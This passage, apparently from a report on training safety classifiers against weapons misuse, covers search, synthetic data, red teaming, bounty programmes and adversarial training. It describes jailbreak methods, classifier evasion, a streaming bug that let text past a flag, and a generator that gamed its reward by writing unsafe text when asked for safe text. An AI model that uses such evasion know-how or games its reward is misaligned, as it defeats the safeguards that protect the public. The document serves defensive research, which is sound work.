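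In one test, Attenberg and Provost varied the base rate of a category of web pages. When the rate fell to one in 10,000, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find any positives in 10,000 draws. Directed search, in which people look for examples themselves, did far better. On another data set, where about one item in 80 was positive, directed search remained as cost-effective as uncertainty sampling until finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, they could pay people online to find several hundred rare pages at about twice the usual cost of labelling. Searching can be cheap because people can imagine what an example might look like and quickly recognise a clear case.

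Attenberg and Provost got the best results by searching until the improvement per unit of cost became small, then switching to uncertainty sampling to refine the boundary. This approach suits catastrophic categories because search can supply the first positives and active learning can then find hard negatives.

Their experiments made search look better than it is in one respect, though. They simulated it by drawing positives at random from a labelled collection, whereas real searchers find only what they think to look for. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception, where articles that use the seemingly precise term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views. Similarly, an analyst who searches an AI company's logs for the name of a pathogen will find people who name it, including many students, and miss anyone careful enough to avoid naming it.

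Analysts can reduce this bias by searching for different parts of a harmful project, such as attempts to avoid suppliers' checks, and by using descriptions as well as names. They can also look for conversations similar to a known case. Attenberg and Provost suggest tools that steer searchers away from examples the classifier already recognises, which would address the blind spot more directly. But searchers still need some idea of what an unfamiliar threat might look like.

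Examples found by search are unsuitable for measuring a classifier's performance. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reports that text search can find useful first positive examples for training, but that non-random sampling can bias estimates of the classifier's performance. Estimating recall on real traffic requires a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities.

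### Leads from account investigations

Investigations can find harmful requests that the classifier missed. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it responds to user reports and outside notices as well as using automated detection. It also lists manual analysis among its methods in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An outside report is especially valuable for training because it can identify a conversation that the classifier scored low. In a similar case from Attenberg and Provost, an advertiser complained about pages where her advert had appeared, and those pages became training data.

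Once investigators identify an account, they can read its other conversations if the company still has them. One suspicious message may lead to many others, including earlier ones that looked innocent on their own. This is probably the best way to get natural examples of a project spread over many requests. Investigators also have evidence about the user's purpose that a labeller reading a single message lacks.

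However, fifty messages from one account are less varied than fifty from different accounts, because they mostly show how one person writes and what that person wanted. If some are used for training and the rest for testing, the classifier may score well by recognising that person's style or project, so developers should put all of an account's messages in the same set.

Investigations are also more likely to find people who attract attention. In OpenAI's 2025 count of users asking about bioweapons or poisons, most of the questions were about poisons, so the count greatly overstates how many accounts would help train a bioweapons classifier.

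### What privacy limits leave available

A company may process far more traffic than it can keep, read or use for training. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees. By default, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. It stores nothing that developers send to its moderation service, so that traffic cannot supply new examples.

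Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the AI provider does not keep their requests or the answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across such a customer's requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. If it finds a risk, staff see only the category and severity of the alert. The customer can choose to share the conversation, for example to appeal or to help an investigation. An attacker using their own account would have no reason to share it, but a company whose account was stolen might.

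Anthropic initially took a stricter approach with Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that from June 2026 it required 30-day retention of requests and answers for its most capable models, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Staff could read conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The policy also covered business customers who previously had zero retention, and many of them objected.

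By September, Anthropic had begun to relax its retention requirement, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It announced a system that stores monitoring data on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default for these models, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic also told customers that it had never trained on business data without explicit permission, so keeping a conversation long enough to investigate it does not make it available as a training example.

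Consumer accounts offer more material, especially once a conversation is flagged. Anthropic keeps flagged consumer conversations for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. A clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* explicitly allowed the company to use them to train models for its Trust and Safety team.

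This exception protects most users' privacy while giving the company examples of likely misuse. It also reinforces the blind spot, because the conversations the company may keep longest and use most freely are mostly those its systems already flag. If analysts discover a new disguise, they may be able to search only the past month of a business customer's traffic for earlier uses, or none of it if the customer has zero retention.

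Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. Markov and colleagues could not release their production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so they published results on public data, even though its distribution differs from that of their production traffic.

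## Generating synthetic examples

When real traffic contains too few harmful requests, a developer can have a language model write some. Synthetic examples cost little to produce, contain no user data and can cover threats that nobody has attempted yet. They also come with a rough label, since the developer knows what it asked the model to write. But the classifier then learns about attackers only from what the developer thought to request and what the model wrote in response.

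### From a rule to a training set

The pipeline in *Constitutional Classifiers* starts from a constitution, a written list of restricted and permitted content. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write queries covering the categories on the list. For example, the chemistry of water purification is a permitted category, so a query might ask why waterworks add chlorine.

An ordinary chat model would refuse to write much of the restricted material, so the team used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It also wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each query. The harmless answers matter because if every dangerous question in the training data had a dangerous answer, an output classifier could learn to recognise the subject and ignore the information in the answer.

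Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. If a refusal stays in the data with the label "harmful", the output classifier learns to classify apologies as harmful. The team used another prompted language model to find and remove accidental refusals, and warns that leaving them in can make the classifier worse.

The next step, data augmentation, turns each example into several that look different but mean the same thing. The team translated and paraphrased examples, varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), applied known jailbreaking techniques, and combined these changes. A paraphrase can change what the original asked for, so its label may be wrong. To catch this in its test prompts, the team had the helpful-only model answer both the original and the altered version, and discarded the altered one if the two answers had too little in common.

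Finally, the team added ordinary harmless requests and answers from outside contractors. Using these instead of users' conversations avoids the privacy limits on real traffic. But the contractors' material probably differs from what users send, so it cannot fully replace real traffic for avoiding false alarms.

Once the pipeline exists, a developer can change the rules and run it again. Sharma and colleagues report that they could quickly adapt their classifiers to newly found weaknesses without collecting data by hand. Developers can also use the labelled text to train other kinds of classifier, such as probes.

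### Hard negatives

A classifier learns little from most harmless text because the text is too easy to classify. Even a poor classifier can tell a request for a sandwich recipe from a request for help with a chemical weapon. Developers get more from hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

Suppose a rule restricts help with purifying certain toxic chemicals. A student asks how to purify a plant dye for a school project using chromatography, a method that separates substances by how fast they move through a material. The request contains the word "purify", names a laboratory technique and asks for a procedure, so a classifier that relies on those features would flag it. If the training data include many such requests labeled "harmless", the classifier can only do well by using something more relevant, such as which substance the person wants to purify.

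The permitted list in the constitution is largely a way to produce hard negatives in bulk, which helps explain why the examples generated from it improved detection so much. Markov and colleagues used sentence templates to produce hard negatives after their classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. They filled the template "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it harmless. The classifier has to learn the combination of insult and group, because neither determines the label by itself.

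Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the classifier's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A weapons classifier could learn from the same kind of pair, in which two requests differ only in the detail that makes one of them dangerous. Weidener and colleagues built sets of protein-design prompts in this form, but for testing.

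Harmful examples can also be written to be hard to classify. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) used GPT-4 to write 6,400 difficult cases for a classifier that looks for sensitive or malicious documents. Of these, 3,000 were dangerous documents that looked safe, 2,500 were safe documents that looked dangerous, and 900 were boundary cases, such as partly redacted files. For catastrophic categories, the dangerous documents that look safe are probably the most useful kind to imitate, because capable attackers disguise what they want.

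On a synthetic benchmark, Dobrovolskyi's classifier wrongly flagged 2% of safe documents, while four prompted commercial models flagged between 22% and 63%. The hard cases can't explain the whole difference. They made up only about 8% of the training data, and the classifier had also learned the benchmark's categories and output format, which the commercial models were given only in the prompt.

Hard negatives also become riskier to use the more closely they resemble harmful requests. When training their chemical weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues left out a batch of model-written queries that were supposed to be harmless, because many were so similar to the restricted categories that they interfered with training. An example helps only if its label is right, and labeling these close cases correctly may take an expert. Chemists can't check the million hard negatives that a developer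 can generate in a few days.

### More data, more variety and larger classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when a developer scales up this approach. They measured recall at a fixed false positive rate, so that a classifier could not score better just by flagging more of everything. Three things raised it:

- **Larger classifiers.** The team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. Recall rose consistently with size. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack also narrowed.
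- **More data.** Classifiers trained on larger portions of the synthetic data caught substantially more attacks.
- **More kinds of augmentation.** Recall generally rose as the team added more ways of altering the examples. This experiment used only a quarter of the training text, so the gain probably came from variety and not from volume.

This is encouraging for a company with almost no natural examples, because it can improve recall by using more computing power. But the test attacks were also constructed. The team took ten questions about chemical weapons and altered them with published jailbreaks, techniques found by its own testers, ciphers, translations and rewording. It kept only the versions that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The experiments therefore show that more synthetic training data helps a classifier catch constructed attacks. They are weaker evidence about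 attacks by people with their own plans, who may ask different questions.

One result suggests that constructed tests can be too easy. The output classifiers did better on attacks with unfamiliar alterations than on attacks with familiar ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the alterations applied to the requests, so the answers were not really unfamiliar to a classifier that reads only answers. Second, some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks seemed to make the model give worse answers, and the team suspects these answers looked more suspicious. A jailbreak that left the quality of the answer intact would be more dangerous and harder to catch.

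### Synthetic data against real data

OpenAI's 2022 experiment allows a more direct comparison with real traffic. Markov and colleagues began with about 90,000 labelled examples from public sources, then added the 69,000 synthetic examples, and then 60,000 labelled examples from production traffic. They trained a classifier at each stage and measured its area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic.

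| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With synthetic and production data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
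| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples raised the score by about 0.07 on average, and the production examples raised it by a further 0.26. The contrast was widest for self-harm, where the classifier was nearly useless until it was trained on production examples.

These results don't rule out using synthetic data to teach a classifier about self-harm. The team built the 69,000 synthetic examples largely to correct biased predictions about hate, and the two hate categories improved a good deal. The production examples also had the advantage of coming from the same traffic as the test. Because the team added them to the synthetic ones, the table doesn't show how well the production examples would have worked alone.

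The team also gave the classifier 100,000 unlabelled production samples and trained it to represent public and production text in similar ways, a technique called domain adversarial training. With public data alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, a much larger gain than the synthetic examples brought. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from unfamiliarity with production traffic, which a company can reduce without finding any new positives. But once the synthetic examples were in the training set, the technique lowered the score for hateful content from 0.551 to 0.476.

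Markov and colleagues found little public data on self-harm, so they started with synthetic text. Their prompts to GPT-3 specified a narrator, a time, a type of text (such as a forum post) and a level of writing, all chosen at random to vary the results. People then labelled the output. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, the team gave GPT-3 real examples to imitate, had people label the results, and saw a clear improvement.

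The classifier got worse when the team skipped the labelling and took each synthetic example's label from the prompt, so that a text counted as harmful if the prompt had asked for something harmful. The team added twice as many of these examples as it had labelled ones. The researchers suspect that the noise outweighed the benefit because they already had a large, high-quality data set, whereas studies that found a benefit had mostly started with a handful of labels. A company starting on a catastrophic category is closer to the second situation, so noisy data might still help it at first.

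### Newer evidence

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, and the newer results are better, but they still don't show that generating more examples is enough. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) generated a million queries, half safe and half unsafe, to train a small safety classifier. They tested it on several public data sets, and the table gives the F1 scores.

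| Synthetic queries added | ToxicChat | WildGuard | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.492 | 0.829 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 | 0.589 | 0.776 | 0.627 |
| 200,000 | 0.581 | 0.813 | 0.650 |
| 500,000 | 0.560 | 0.796 | 0.661 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.554 | 0.855 | 0.647 |

On ToxicChat, the score rose with the first 100,000 queries and fell partway back with the next 900,000. On WildGuard, the smaller amounts lowered the score and only the full million raised it. On OpenAI's data, the score stayed within 0.03 of its starting value. These results come from only one small classifier, but adding more queries did not steadily improve its score on any of the three data sets.

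Choosing synthetic examples carefully helped much more than adding more. Ilin and colleagues converted the synthetic queries into embeddings, compared them with real examples and kept only those above a similarity threshold. Training on this smaller set raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. But the filter needs real examples for comparison, which a weapons classifier lacks. It also discards synthetic queries unlike those examples, including realistic ones that disguise a request in a new way.

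The other cleaning method has a similar drawback. It removes examples that the classifier still gets badly wrong after several rounds of training, on the assumption that most are mislabelled. F1 rose on all four test sets, but the method can also remove correctly labelled examples of unusual attacks. In a catastrophic category, it would be worth having an expert review the removed examples.

Wrong labels can also come from the way a developer trains the generator. Ilin and colleagues rewarded theirs for writing queries that the classifier misjudged, hoping to get subtle ones. Instead, the generator began to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and the reverse. The classifier's correct judgments then counted as errors because they didn't match the requested labels. After two rounds of this, the retrained classifier's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.47, down from 0.69 before it saw any of the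 generator's output.

In a small test, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models produced harmful output about equally often whether the harmful text they were given was real or synthetic. The researchers had a model without refusal training rewrite 200 harmful posts from the web forum 4chan, and kept the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation classifier still flagged. They then gave both versions to nine language models along with nine harmless tasks, such as translation. Qwen3 produced something harmful in an average of 4.9 tasks with the real posts and 5.0 with the rewrites, and the other models' results were just as close.

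This is weak evidence about training classifiers. The test measured how chat models respond, and every synthetic post was a rewrite of a real one, so it could not show whether a generator would produce the same range of posts without real ones to work from. The researchers also dropped the 16 rewrites that the moderation classifier no longer flagged. Some were presumably no longer harmful, but any that still were would have been the most interesting cases for someone building a classifier.

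The most worrying result comes from image classification. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise injuries in photographs of simulated disasters, with actors in make-up and medical dummies as the casualties. They had only 362 usable images, and four hours of work typically added just 8 to 16 more. Image generators could produce thousands in two days. The team used several generators to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class, and compared the results with AugMix, which just makes distorted copies of real images. No generator consistently beat AugMix across the five tasks.

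To find out why, the team picked about 50 of the best images from each of five generators and ran classifiers trained on real photographs and AugMix copies on them. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the synthetic images than on comparable real ones. The generated injuries tended to be clean, well-lit, typical examples, whereas real photographs had dirt, bad angles and people half hidden. The classifiers already handled typical cases, so more typical examples added little.

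Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparison on photographs of welds, where real data were much less scarce. Recall, averaged over good and defective welds, was 80.5% with AugMix and between 75.4% and 77.8% with the generators. But mixing the hand-picked images with real ones and applying AugMix to both improved on AugMix alone in some tasks.

These are image classifiers, and the team warns against extending the results to every field with little data. A language model may do better, since it was probably trained on far more chemistry than an image generator was on photographs of disaster casualties. But a model asked to write a harmful request about a pathogen may well produce a textbook case that states its purpose and names the organism. A classifier trained on such examples would be best at catching the people who are easiest to catch, and a test set of such examples would overstate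 its recall.

### Learning the generator's style

Text from a language model usually has recognisable features, such as complete sentences, correct spelling and recurring phrases. If most of the harmful training examples come from a model and most of the harmless ones come from people, a classifier can score well by detecting whether a model wrote the text. In use, it would miss a short, misspelt request from a real attacker, and might flag a harmless user who pasted in text from a chatbot.

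OpenAI's classifier made this kind of error with human-written data. It gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol. Many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets, so it had probably learned to associate the symbol with hate.

The pipeline's design affects how likely such shortcuts are. Ilin and colleagues used models with safety restrictions to write the safe queries and models without them to write the unsafe ones, so the two sets may differ in style as well as content. In Anthropic's pipeline, the same model wrote both the harmful and the harmless answers. The permitted list may also help, because it gives the classifier plenty of harmless machine-written text. Sharma and colleagues attribute the list's benefit to a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless content, but some of it could come from removing this shortcut.

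Markov and colleagues looked for shortcuts directly by taking training examples that the classifier flagged and deleting pieces of text one at a time for as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving roughly the part the classifier was reacting to. In about 97% of cases the remaining text was unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised. The team labelled these fragments and added them back to the training data. If the same procedure reduced a synthetic weapons request to a phrase like "provide a comprehensive overview", the developer would know that the classifier had learned the generator's typical phrasing.

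### Threats that nobody wrote down

A generator that follows a constitution can produce many variations on the listed threats, but nothing in the constitution directs it to produce threats that the list omits, and generating more data won't fix this. Ilin and colleagues suspect that missing categories explain their poor results on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data. Their F1 never rose above 0.66 however many queries they added, while the best existing classifier reached 0.81.

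Coverage can be thin even within a listed category, since language models tend to repeat themselves. When Chu and colleagues asked a model for 100 unique harmful questions in each of ten categories, they kept only 50 per category after removing those that were poor or too similar to others. Adding random details to the prompt, as OpenAI did for self-harm, helps reduce repetition, but someone still has to think of which details to vary.

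*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a way to find the gaps automatically. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into tens of thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The team identified features that seemed relevant to safety and checked which ones an existing set of safety examples never activated. A language model then wrote new prompts from descriptions of those features, and the team kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. A small number of these examples covered nearly all of the target features, while random samples of existing data and general safety prompts left substantial gaps.

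The team developed this method to teach a model when to refuse, but a developer could use it the same way to train classifiers. Its success on coverage is partly circular, because the team selected examples that activated the same features it then counted. The method also can't find a threat that the model has no concept of, and it could easily miss a harmful project made up of ordinary steps, because each step activates only ordinary features. It is better used to catch what the rule writers overlooked than to replace them.

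### Two checks on synthetic data

A developer can test for both of these problems before relying on the data. To check for differences in style, it can train a second classifier to tell real text from synthetic text. The two sets should have the same label and cover the same subjects, because otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the topic instead. If it does no better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the synthetic text is realistic in every way the classifier could detect. If it is right 95% of the time, the developer should find out which features distinguish the synthetic text.

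The check is weak when there are few natural examples of harmful requests. Suppose a developer can spare 20 real harmful requests for the final test and adds 20 synthetic ones. The detector would have to classify at least 26 of the 40 correctly for the probability of doing that well by guessing to fall below 5%, so the test could miss a moderate difference between real and synthetic requests. The developer can run a much larger test on harmless requests, which are plentiful. This would reveal most of the patterns the generator introduces, except those that appear only when it writes harmful text.

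Synthetic examples may still be useful even if a detector can tell them from real ones. If the synthetic text is a little too polite, but equally so in harmful and harmless examples, the safety classifier can't use politeness to predict the label. Telltale features are more worrying when they are more common in one class than in the other. To check whether the classifier relies on them, the developer can have the generator rewrite real harmless requests without changing their meaning. If the classifier's scores go up, it is treating the generator's style as a sign of danger.

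A detector that fails doesn't prove that the data are good either. Zhang and colleagues used an image model's internal representation to measure how far each generator's images were from real ones. Generators whose images were closer generally gave better results, but one of the closest also produced some of the easiest images to classify. A developer should therefore test difficulty separately, as the study did, by training a classifier on the available real data and comparing its recall on real and synthetic examples.

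A developer can check for gaps in coverage by removing every training example from one subcategory, such as getting around suppliers' checks, then retraining the classifier and measuring recall on the removed examples. The original and retrained classifiers need the same false positive rate for their recall to be comparable. If recall on that subcategory falls from 95% to 90%, the classifier has learned something general about harmful requests. If it falls to 30%, the classifier mostly recognises the kinds of requests it was trained on, and would probably miss a threat that isn't in the constitution. Repeating the test for each subcategory shows how much the results vary.

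In a related test, Sharma and colleagues tried their system on 5,681 attacks that disguised requests using only techniques and alterations they had left out when augmenting the training data. The system blocked about 95% of the attacks, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. This is good evidence that the classifiers can handle new disguises. But the underlying questions were about chemical weapons, which the constitution covers in detail, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a new kind of threat.

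Leaving out a subcategory comes closer to that, but it is still likely to give too favourable an answer. Subcategories overlap, and examples about buying a chemical may mention the supplier's checks even after the examples about evading them are removed. The developer should therefore remove examples by what they contain and not just by the rule that produced them. A harder problem to fix is that the omitted subcategory probably has more in common with the rest of the training data than an unanticipated threat would, because the same people thought of it and the same model wrote its examples. If recall is poor even on the omitted subcategory, the developer has good reason to expect worse recall on a threat nobody anticipated.

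## Using examples from red teams

A developer that writes its own synthetic attacks gets only those its staff and models can produce. Red teaming adds more by having people or programs try to make a system fail, so that the developer can find its weaknesses before someone else does. For a safety classifier, this mostly means looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or structuring a request that get a model to give help it should refuse. The developer gets examples of serious attempts to get past the classifier and some idea of how hard it is to succeed.

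### Experts, bounty hunters and programs

Subject experts know which questions a person planning an attack would need answered and can tell whether an answer would help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes four novel biological threat scenarios, which the company developed with feedback from independent experts. Red teamers attempted six tasks based on these scenarios, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. But a virologist isn't necessarily good at jailbreaks, and may ask the right question in plain words that a classifier would easily catch.

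Bounty hunters, whom a company pays for each weakness they find, bring variety and persistence. The group that Sharma and colleagues recruited for Anthropic included university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and motivated newcomers. But most bounty hunters can't judge whether an answer about chemistry is correct, so the company has to grade the answers. They also have little reason to do more than the payment requires.

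In automated red teaming, a language model or a search algorithm produces the attacks. It can produce far more than people can, and the developer can run it again whenever the classifier changes. Sharma and colleagues gave a model without refusal training descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to write new attacks. A model prompted this way will probably write variations on the techniques it was given. Automated search also needs an automatic way to score success, so it can exploit mistakes in the scoring.

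### Anthropic's first bounty programme

Anthropic ran its first bounty programme for these classifiers with HackerOne, which organises such programmes. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of the 800 applicants. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered at least three blocks. According to Anthropic's summary, they spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. The team's central estimate, based on usage logs and a survey, was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant.

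The participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because a complex weapons project needs many detailed answers, and a non-expert needs to get them reliably.

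A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, although nine contained passing answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and no participant had passing answers to more than six across all their reports.

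However, this was the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A classifier that strict blocks many harmless rewordings along with the harmful ones, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to get past it. The programme showed that classifiers could withstand thousands of hours of red teaming when the developer accepted that many false alarms, but it didn't show that a usable product could.

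One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a bug had caused it. The system kept sending text for up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer, which a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed.

Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and earned a total of $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The two challenges had different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the invited group's failure to find a universal jailbreak was not good evidence that nobody could.

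The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this objection with a simple model of a multi-step project. They assume that a person succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Based on their best red teamer, they also assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of completing ten steps then falls from about 60% without safeguards to about 7% with them.

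The team acknowledges that its model treats the steps as independent and doesn't allow the attacker to retry. The model also assumes that the attacker needs help with every step. Someone who can already do nine of the ten steps needs only one good answer, so a partial jailbreak may be enough.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts

By January 2026, Anthropic had a much more practical system, a cascade with a probe as its first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that it refused only 0.05% of production traffic. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

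The team defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The discovery rate is the number of these vulnerabilities found per thousand requests the red teamers sent.

| System | Red-team requests | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
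| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| January 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

This rate measures how often a given amount of testing produces a serious break. It is fairer than a count because the four systems received very different amounts of testing. But the counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 requests would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The January system is probably more robust than the oldest one, but the table has too little data to establish that it is better than the two in between.

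The tests also changed over time. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a reward of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the last two systems in the table, the maximum reward was $35,000, and the team had replaced four of the eight questions.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts does not imply a recall of 99.9995%, because the attempts include everything the red teamers sent, harmful or not, and a vulnerability is a method of attack, not a single request that got through. The classifier could miss thousands of harmful requests without adding to the count of vulnerabilities, as long as no method worked on more than five of the questions. Once someone finds a method that works, they can use it as often as they like, and the classifier's recall on requests that use it may be close to zero.

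The rate also depends on how people test. If every red teamer sent twice as many hopeless requests, the rate would halve even though the classifier hadn't changed. The January figures work out to about one request every 32 seconds, so many requests were probably automated or slight variations on earlier ones.

Red teamers' skill matters at least as much. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got past the two-classifier cascade and produced answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert red teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A low discovery rate among bounty hunters may therefore be weak evidence about what a skilled and determined group could do.

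### Turning attacks into training data

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of this method on a classifier meant never to fail. As a harmless stand-in for preventing a catastrophe, the classifier had to reject any story continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote continuations with injuries that the classifier let through, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to make more. The contractors then got a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. The team added the examples from each round to the training data and trained a new classifier.

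Adversarial training made failures harder to find but didn't eliminate them. The average time to find one rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. The team also tested each version on 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 were injurious, and every version missed two or three. A developer who looked only at that test would not have seen the improvement.

The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. A story generator can replace a rejected continuation with a new one, but a chat service can't refuse that many of its users' harmless requests. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers, who searched differently, found more blatant ones with the same tool. A classifier trained only on the contractors' examples would have learned little about the blatant failures, which mattered most.

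Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to carry out the attacks, but failed. OpenAI has since built such a model, called GPT-Red, which improves by playing repeatedly against a defending model. So far it is strongest at prompt injection, in which text from a user or a website is used to override a model's instructions. Its success therefore doesn't yet show that such attackers can produce good training examples for weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* still lists better training data from automated red teaming as future work.

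Red-team requests also need careful labels. Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the requests from the first bounty programme and gave them to a model with no refusal training and no classifiers. The model answered only about 16% of them with at least half the expected detail. The team thinks participants trying to avoid the classifiers had probably changed their questions so much that they were no longer asking for the dangerous information. If a developer labelled all of these requests as harmful, the classifier would learn to flag vague questions about science.

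The team recommends keeping an automated attack for training only if it gets a harmful answer from a model that doesn't refuse. Automated red teaming improved the bounty programme's prototype, but the team left it out of the later chemical weapons classifiers because its hard negatives were too ambiguous. Training the protected model to refuse successful attacks couldn't replace a classifier because, in early experiments, what the model learned from attacks in ordinary text didn't reliably carry over to settings such as computer code.

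### Learning from one new attack

A developer may have only one example of a new attack when it first needs to respond. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a classifier can learn from one example. The team gave a language model one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. The model summarised each strategy and then wrote variants aimed at other harmful requests, with up to 1,000 attempts per type. The team retrained an input classifier on the variants and on ordinary conversations, and set its threshold to keep refusals at about the same level as before.

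The success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same six types of attack, and more than 15-fold for modified versions that the classifier hadn't been trained on. When the team trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples instead of variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

The experiment assumed that the developer would recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. In catastrophic categories this assumption is the weak point, because someone with a working jailbreak and a serious plan will keep quiet about it. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. The method is much more useful if red teamers find the attack first, and bounties give them a reason to report it.

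Companies have since adopted this approach. OpenAI has a rapid response team for GPT-5.6. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again. Retesting should include new variants of the attack as well as the original, because the classifier may have learned to block only the reported version.

### Testing with new red teamers

Red teamers have habits, and one person may send 500 versions of the same idea. A developer should therefore put all of a person's attempts in either the training set or the test set, as with the messages of one suspicious account.

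Cunningham and colleagues' main set of recorded attacks contains about 7,000 exchanges, all from red teamers whose work had never gone into training a classifier. The team used the set to choose how much weight to give each classifier when combining two, so it wasn't completely held out. This probably made little difference to their best combination, since equal weights did almost as well.

Even if no red teamer's examples appear in both the training and test sets, the test isn't fully independent. Red teamers learn from one another and from published jailbreaks, and those in a bounty programme all work on the same few questions. A developer can make the test harder by also holding out some questions and types of attack from training.

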